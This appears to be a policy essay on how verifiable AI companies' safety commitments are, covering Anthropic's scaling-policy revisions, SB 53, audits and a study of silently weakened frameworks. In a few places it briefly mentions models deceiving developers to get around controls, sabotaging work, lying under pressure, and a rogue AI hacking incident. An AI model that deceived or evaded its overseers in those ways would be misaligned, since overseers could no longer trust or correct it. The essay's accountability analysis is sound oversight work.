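Intervals are easier to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. The policy also calls for quarterly updates to the board on reports of possible breaches and an outside review of procedures "on approximately an annual basis". It promises several other things "promptly" or "regularly", wording that would earn only 1 point for deadline.

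Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to include evaluation results for each model it covers, but doesn't specify how recent the tests must be. Its first policy was stricter, requiring new evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The new rule also required testing when a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, had grown fourfold.

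In that case, the definite interval let Anthropic detect and report a delay of only three days. Its explanation is also plausible, because a hurried test may miss what a model can do. But a longer interval is riskier when models improve quickly. The fourfold rule partly addressed this by requiring an earlier test if a model grew fast enough. NAVER's abandoned three-month rule was similar, requiring an early test after a sixfold rise in performance.

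OpenAI's framework is vaguer about repeated testing. It calls for automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, along with "periodic deeper dives" to check that the automated results are valid. "Periodic" could mean every month or every two years.

### When will the promised safeguards be ready?

Anthropic's policy contains no calendar dates for future work. The company puts those in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is not binding. As of 19 October 2026, the roadmap listed five dated goals, due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027. They include a system that can investigate cyberattacks with little or no human help, due on 1 January, and a broad improvement in security, due on 1 July.

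A goal can also have a firm date but a vague standard for completion. For the security goal, Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. If the list had 40 items, 25 might satisfy one reader and 35 another. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic will publish either a proposal for the policy framework on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Under a similar earlier goal, it promised to set a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one within six weeks of finishing an internal report on how long it keeps customers' data. It finished the report on 29 March 2026 and met the deadline by announcing on 5 May that there would be no new goal.

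The dates have also changed. Anthropic was due to finish planning a highly isolated research environment by 15 May 2026. On 5 May, it postponed the deadline to 30 September so that it could use the staff and resources for the broader security goal. It later reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had not worked on physical security to the same extent. Anthropic also aimed to check by 1 October that its models' training matched the principles it has published for them. It retired that goal on 19 October, reporting that it had done much of the work but had tested its arguments less extensively than it intended.

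These delays are visible partly because Anthropic published its target dates. A company that sets no dates has no missed deadlines to report. The delays also show that somebody has to decide when one safety project should give way to another, and the roadmap doesn't identify that person. Its current goals have labels such as "Security" and "Safeguards", but Anthropic doesn't assign any of them to a named office.

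## Could an outsider show that a commitment had been broken?

Outsiders know that Anthropic missed some of its roadmap dates because Anthropic reported the delays. To show, without a company's admission, that it has broken a commitment, outsiders need an action defined clearly enough to recognise, a deadline, and evidence they can obtain. If any of these is missing, the company can dispute the claim.

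The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 include an example of each gap. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared those promises with what the companies had published. The companies promised to protect children, for example, but didn't specify what that would involve. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit because it works with two child-protection organisations, but also noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody could show that Meta had broken the promise, because almost any helpful step would count as keeping it.

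The companies also promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws in their AI systems. Such schemes, known as bug bounties, are easy to recognise, and companies that run them have good reason to advertise them. Wang and colleagues found no such scheme at eight of the sixteen companies by the end of 2024, more than 15 months after most of the companies had signed. But the companies had set no date for starting, so each of the eight could still have replied that its scheme was on the way.

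Another promise was to run programmes to detect insiders who might steal model weights. This is a specific action, but it happens inside the company. Only Anthropic had published evidence of such a programme, and the other fifteen may or may not have had one.

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and answered them for all sixteen companies. They counted only what each company had published itself by 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple lowest, with 13.3 per cent. The average was 53 or 54 per cent, depending on the version of the paper.

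The companies did worst on securing model weights. The paper's summary gives their average score as 17 per cent, but the results section of the conference version gives 22.9. Only the lower figure fits the other results. Sixteen companies were scored on three questions each, for a possible total of 48 points, and 22.9 per cent of that is 11. But eleven companies scored nothing and none got all three points, so the other five could have had at most ten between them.

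Even yes-or-no questions left plenty of room for interpretation. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 per cent, before the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Slightly more than half of the final scores were ones, so two people guessing in those proportions would disagree about half the time. On that basis, a rough estimate of Krippendorff's alpha is

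1 − 0.244/0.499 = 0.51

which is well below the level that Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions. Wang and colleagues say that ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that received one may still have acted on the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some companies may also have given governments information that they aren't free to publish.

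How much a zero should worry a reader depends on how likely the company would be to publish evidence if it had kept its promise. Suppose that 60 per cent of companies have a programme for detecting insider threats, but only one in ten of those discloses it. The chance that a silent company has one is

(0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.57

so its silence is very weak evidence. Now suppose that 60 per cent of companies run a bug bounty and nine in ten of those advertise it. The chance that a company advertising no bounty has one is

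(0.6 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.13

so here silence is fairly good evidence of a broken promise.

### Promises to publish

An outsider can show that a company has broken a promise to publish something, because anyone can check online whether it was published. The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not published one when they carried out their study, many months later: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still counted Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the companies without a framework.

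Proving the breach had little effect, because the Seoul commitments carry no penalty. The six companies also avoided some criticism, because SaferAI rated only published frameworks. Cohere published one and scored 8 per cent, while Mistral AI published none and received no score.

xAI provides a similar case. Its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. This was easy to notice because the release was public. But a promise to share results needs to specify that they will appear by the day of release. Otherwise a company could publish them months later, when many people were already using the model, and argue that it had kept its word.

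### Can auditors report what they find?

Most safety commitments concern work inside the company, so outsiders need somebody they trust to check it. Three of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated scored at least 50 per cent for external audit. G42 scored 90 per cent for promising annual outside audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for a review about once a year, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50 per cent because it requires outside checks of its security controls but does not promise an audit of whether it follows its whole framework.

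Because Anthropic's policy limits the review to procedure, a reviewer could confirm that the company finished an assessment and sent it to the right people, but would have no mandate to say that the assessment was wrong or that the safeguards it described didn't work.

The public also learns little from an audit if the company controls the report. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve companies scored 0 per cent. If an evaluator finds that a company skipped half of its promised tests, but the contract lets the company decide what to release, the company could publish a summary of only the tests it ran. Readers would then take the audit as reassurance.

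Practice is sometimes better than the frameworks. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute published unfavourable findings about OpenAI's Astra model. But a reader can't tell how many unfavourable findings were never published. Researchers who test a company's product without an invitation may also fear legal action from the company. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that companies' protections for such researchers were unclear and uneven.

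California's legislators may stop letting major AI companies choose whether to have third-party safety auditors. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would require these auditors and extend the state's existing rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### What California, the European Union and New York require

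The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, turned some voluntary commitments into legal duties from January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Besides publishing a framework and complying with it, these companies have duties with their own deadlines:

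| Duty | When it is due | Who receives the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | Before or at release | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
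| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The first two duties are easy for outsiders to check. If a company covered by the law released a model today with no report on its risks, as xAI did with Grok 4, it would break the law as well as its own promise. The duty to justify changes should also make revisions easier to notice.

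The public can't check the other duties directly. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and the summaries about internal use from the state's public-records law, so journalists can't request them. The office will publish only anonymised incident totals, starting in 2027. Companies may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

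SB 53 gives one outsider, the state's Attorney General, much better access. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them. The Attorney General can also investigate, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

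The European Union has gone further in specifying what frameworks must contain. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties under the EU's AI Act, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework that signatories submit to the AI Office must meet specified criteria for managing risk. A regulator can therefore object that a framework is inadequate or that the company hasn't followed it. But because the framework goes to the AI Office, a regulator may be able to prove a breach that the public could not.

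The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for the most advanced models. New York's law is the RAISE Act.

### The first test of SB 53

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards to prevent the model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

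OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe the model had this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

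This commitment seems to pass the test for falsifiability. It required safeguards by the time of release, and the safety report provided public evidence. The dispute was about whether the condition that triggered the requirement had been met. To show that an if-then promise has been broken, an outsider must also be able to show that its condition was met. Even accepting OpenAI's reading would not have settled this, because the company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

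OpenAI's interpretation may have been sincere, but it published the clarification when it released the model the rule applied to. If it had revised the framework a month earlier, readers could have judged the new rule before knowing which product would benefit from it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

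### Lawsuits that don't depend on the frameworks

California has acted more openly over OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced in late September that the state was demanding information as part of a formal investigation. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the state wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. A subpoena can give the state the kind of evidence that other outsiders lack.

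California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the accusations include making deceptive safety claims. No court has ruled on the accusations yet.

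A state can argue that a company deceived people or created a public nuisance without proving that it broke its own framework. Such arguments may be useful because SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A serious intrusion that injures nobody can easily fall outside this definition.

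Florida brought an earlier case, in June 2026, under its own law against deceptive practices. The state accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of hiding ChatGPT's risks and, as Fortune (2026) reports, of suppressing internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General makes the allegations about OpenAI's public statements from "personal knowledge", and all the others "upon information and belief". This wording is standard in legal complaints, but it also fits the position of any outsider, who can quote a company's public statements but usually needs documents or witnesses from inside the company to find out what it did.

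The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is trying to obtain such documents. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations and asked for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency also wanted Anthropic's executives to testify and was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

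With documents about safeguards and incidents, the FTC could compare what companies told customers with what they knew. That works best for specific claims. If a company said that it tested every model for a certain danger before release, one untested model would make the claim false. Investigators would struggle to find any document that contradicted a vaguer claim, such as that the company took safety seriously.

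### Does the law reward vagueness?

Suppose one company promises to retest its models every 90 days and another promises to retest them "periodically". Both finish a round of tests on day 93. Under SB 53, the first company has failed to comply with its own framework and could face a fine, while the second has done nothing wrong. A lawyer would advise the first company to replace "every 90 days" with "periodically" in the next version of its framework.

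In 2024, before SB 53 existed, Anthropic disclosed that a round of evaluations had finished three days late. A company that disclosed the same thing today about a framework covered by SB 53 would be admitting a violation. The law excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a company that sincerely tried to meet its own deadline and failed.

The incentive may be weak. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and an Attorney General has little reason to pursue a three-day delay. Even the maximum fine is small for a company with billions in revenue. A company may worry more about embarrassment, or about how others could use an official finding that it had broken the law.

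Some companies seem to keep their legal commitments separate from their fuller ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues chose to rate the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI now designates its Frontier Governance Framework under California law, instead of the Preparedness Framework that the Midas Project accused it of breaking. The companies may want to limit what a state could enforce, or a separate document may just be the simplest way to cover the topics regulators ask for in the form they require.

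Lawmakers can make vagueness less useful to companies by setting minimum requirements for what a safety framework must contain, but SB 53 does this only loosely. It requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. A company can't leave out a topic, but it could perhaps describe its approach to outside assessment as inviting experts "where appropriate". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that the law is a foundation with limited reach, and questions whether rules centred on disclosure are enough for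 catastrophic risks.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats how much detail to require as one of the choices California still faces in putting the law into effect. Waiting could leave the public exposed to serious risks, but acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, which is a strong argument against writing particular tests or safeguards into law.

It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to specify the missing details themselves. A state could require that every threshold in a framework come with an action, a responsible office, a maximum time and a public record that would show whether the company had acted. The company would choose these terms and could change them by publishing a justification. Some companies would choose very lax terms, such as a year to respond to a dangerous result, but readers could see this and compare it with what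 competitors promise.

Companies that already make specific promises might welcome such a rule, because their competitors could no longer avoid legal risk by being vague. In August 2026 OpenAI said California's law should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

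Courts could give companies a reason to write safety frameworks clearly, without new legislation. They often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they read frameworks the same way, OpenAI's description of its wording as ambiguous would have counted against it in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But a framework is not a contract with the public, and courts tend to be cautious about imposing penalties under unclear rules, so a company might still benefit from its own vague wording.

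## What happens to specific commitments when a framework is revised?

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and xAI has published five versions of its framework since February 2025. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened or removed the commitment. Companies that published an account of their revisions clearly announced just over a third of the changes. California and the EU require companies to explain revisions, but neither makes them list every commitment that changed.

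### Following a commitment from one version to the next

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be found, partly from the Internet Archive, along with whatever each company published about its revisions. The collection has 43 framework files, including nine that companies swapped in without changing the version number. Meta's February 2025 framework covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. By late March, Meta had replaced the file, under the same version number, with one that no longer covered models that only matched them.

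Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version of the framework and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu also recorded new commitments.

A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "aim to" counts, but renumbering a section doesn't. If a company made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

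Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta clearly announced a change when it wrote that its response to "high" risk had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft partly announced one. It mentioned "adjusting" how often it would update its framework, but readers had to compare the two versions to find that the interval between reviews had gone from six months to twelve. OpenAI did not mention a change to outside access. In 2023 it had promised to keep giving researchers and governments access to its models, but by 2025 it offered only outside evaluation at its own discretion.

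The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account doesn't identify. The strict version treats a partial announcement as silence:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes, including 10 new commitments, when it replaced the 2023 trial version of its framework in April 2025. It clearly announced 18 of these changes, partly announced 14 and said nothing about the other 10.

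strict rate = (10 + 14)/42 = 0.57

lenient rate = 10/42 = 0.24

### What companies changed and what they announced

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
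| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| NAVER 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the eight revisions for which developers published an account, 64 per cent of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30 per cent on the lenient one. Zhu excludes xAI from these rates because it published no accounts. The omission makes the industry look more open than it is. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the rates to 71 and 43 per cent.

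The 75 per cent figure for weakening covers only commitments that already existed. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would fall to 48 per cent of all material changes. That would be too generous, since a new commitment may be only a statement that the company "may" do something. But the additions show that companies were adding to their frameworks as well as loosening them. The figures also give every change equal weight, so Microsoft's longer review interval counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause.

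On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely, but they more often described weakenings too vaguely for a reader to identify them. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may be more eager to describe the new measures they worked on.

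California began requiring developers to justify changes to their frameworks in January 2026. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent.

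Readers don't necessarily learn more about what changed from a longer explanation. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but on the strict reading it did not announce 58 of the 86 material changes. A redline, which marks every edit to the old text, is more reliable. Anthropic published one for version 3.1 and wrote that the version's two main updates did not significantly change the policy's substance. Zhu found five material changes between the two versions, four of which weakened the policy. The redline showed all five, while the written summaries clearly announced only three. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. A redline would satisfy this requirement, although Zhu acknowledges that it doesn't show which edits matter.

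Zhu is the only person who has checked the coding behind these rates, and other AI models agreed with it only weakly on what counted as announced. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed passages and recoded many silent changes as partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is also uncertain, because it depends on the distinction between full and partial announcements, where the models disagreed most.

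### Two figures that disappeared

Companies often removed a number from a threshold when they revised it. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind set one threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the model must already have been used this way, and progress must be substantially faster than "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

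Google DeepMind had offered the doubling only as an example, so the company was never strictly bound by it. But the figure and the dates gave outsiders something to measure progress against. Suppose AI advanced by 10 units a year in 2020–2024, 15 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The year 2026 would clearly count as a doubling under the old wording. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind could treat 2025 as part of the historical record and point out that progress was only a third faster than the year before, so earlier acceleration would make it easier to argue that the latest speed is normal.

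xAI's lost figure concerned honesty. In its December 2025 framework, the company said it would accept the risk of releasing a system only if its dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It planned to add thresholds based on other tests. This was a very lax limit, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would have passed, but anyone with access to the model could have run the test. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Outsiders have no way to tell how large that margin is.

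Anthropic still defines its threshold for AI-driven research partly as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but it has had to explain the phrase twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 of its framework left unclear whether the phrase meant doubling the growth of AI's abilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified the first meaning in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it added that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, each explanation gave outsiders a more exact claim to dispute, whereas Google DeepMind took that kind of claim away when it removed its figure.

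### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first policy, in 2023, that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements in time. It loosened this commitment in October 2024. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two executives could approve simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu counts this change as a silent weakening.

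Anthropic's promise was still strong in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which it presented as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became so capable that it needed better security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training until that security was in place. Anthropic even promised to delete model weights in some circumstances.

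Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced these commitments with promises that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. The table compares the two approaches, using the current wording for the newer one.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
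| Anthropic has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Competitors may be close, and their safeguards are weak or unknown | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | No commitment to delay |
| A competitor has passed the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No commitment to delay |

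The biggest change is in the third row. The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless it could point to a reckless competitor, while the new one allows it to continue unless it has good evidence that it is either well ahead or among careful companies. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either is true. The two promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help design new biological weapons would not trigger them unless it crossed that threshold too.

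Anthropic openly announced that it was dropping the pause, and Zhu codes the change that way. It did not mention some smaller changes. It had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Anthropic also added substantial new duties, including regular Risk Reports and the roadmap of dated goals.

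None of the four later versions restored the pause. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that Anthropic could pause even where the policy did not require it, but a company always has that freedom. Version 3.2 strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report, but it loosened the rule on internal sharing. Anthropic must now share the complete report with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

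### The case for flexible commitments

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing while others continued might not make the world safer, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, makes a broader case based on how the old policy worked in practice. He credits it with one partial success, getting the company to make its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took co-operation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without a public goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but the target,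 though ambitious, was one the company could reach.

The next level, as Karnofsky understood it, would have required Anthropic to protect its models from hackers backed by the most powerful states, possibly within two years. He saw no way to do that without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on unlikely solutions or work on ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came. He compares this to training for a race, where trying to beat your own best time will probably make you faster than aiming for the world record.

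Karnofsky also thought the policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have forced Anthropic to stop, so there was strong pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he says he felt the pressure.

Karnofsky's last point is that a company that pauses when it can't rule out danger may have to wait a long time before it can persuade anyone else to join it. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused would look alarmist in the meantime, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He thinks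 a lone pause could still be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to specify them in advance.

The roadmap gives these arguments some support. Anthropic met its goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, even though missing it would not have blocked any release. But it postponed or retired other goals, and the earlier progress against jailbreaks came while the threat of a pause was still in force. Karnofsky believes the public goal mattered more than the threat. Nobody can yet tell whether he is right, because Anthropic removed the threat less than a year ago.

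### Did Anthropic's staff present the policy as binding?

The critics' main complaint is about trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Other critics say that people chose jobs or supported the company partly because of the promise to pause.

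Habryka also points to an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he was defending the clarity of the text and never claimed it would not change. That is a fair reading of his words, but a reader in 2023 could easily have taken them as reassurance that Anthropic would pause.

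Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But he accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it was binding itself, and that the company is responsible for this. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee who supports the new version, says the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

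The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks people should still hold a company accountable for breaking a promise it should never have made.

### When is a company entitled to change its promise?

The best reason for a company to change a promise is that it learned something after making it. In 2023 Anthropic required its tests to leave a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. After a year of trying, it found that nobody could predict such a buffer with confidence, and it dropped the figure in version 2.0 of its framework. Under Zhu's rules, this kind of change counts as a weakening, but keeping the number would have implied a precision that the tests didn't have. Anthropic also had to run the tests to learn that the uncertainty over biological weapons would last so long.

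Competition is a much weaker reason for changing course, because everyone involved knew about it from the start. When METR introduced these policies in 2023, it warned that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and it suggested an escape clause for that case. Anthropic later included a narrow one. Karnofsky says the lack of strong regulation had been known for some time when he rewrote the policy. He also says he suspected early on that no company could protect its models from powerful states if advanced AI arrived soon, but thought the goal was worth stating anyway.

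Those are good reasons not to make an unconditional promise. They may also be good reasons to withdraw Anthropic's, since a pause that makes the world less safe is unwise even if a company promised it. But they don't excuse Anthropic for presenting the promise as firm while benefiting from people's trust. A company that knows its promise depends on what its competitors do can state that condition from the start, as Anthropic now does.

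The pressure on risk assessment supports letting an independent body decide when a model has crossed a threshold, which Anthropic could have done while keeping the consequence of crossing it. If following a rule would hurt a company, the company has a motive to decide that the rule doesn't apply. Removing the consequence reduces that motive, and it may have made Anthropic more candid. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, a finding that Karnofsky had feared it would be under pressure to avoid. Securities law may have had as much to do with that disclosure, because a company can face lawsuits for leaving an important risk out of a prospectus.

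A company can set rules for how it changes its framework. Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so readers may get no warning. It could instead promise that no weakening would apply until 90 days after publication, with a stated exception for emergencies. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it would find it harder to loosen a rule right before releasing a model that would have broken it.

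## How can plans for harms be compared fairly with promises of benefits?

The commitments in companies' safety frameworks are plans for what the companies will do, while most of their statements about benefits are forecasts of what AI will or could do. Anyone who compares the two will probably find one more concrete, but that may be only because plans are being compared with forecasts, whether they concern harms or benefits.

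Amodei's essay of November 2026 opens with a forecast of AI's benefits that contains no figures or dates. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a later passage, in which Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei looks far more definite about harms than about benefits in these passages, but a chief executive can easily set a date for a decision about the company's own computers and can't know when a cure will be found.

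### Four kinds of statement

A fair comparison starts by sorting statements into four groups: forecasts of benefits, forecasts of harms, plans to deliver benefits, and plans to address harms. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, a March 2026 web page by Bret Taylor, has examples of all four. Taylor chairs the board of the foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

| | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
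| Forecast | AI could bring "faster medical breakthroughs" and higher productivity | Advanced models will present "new challenges that are already surfacing" |
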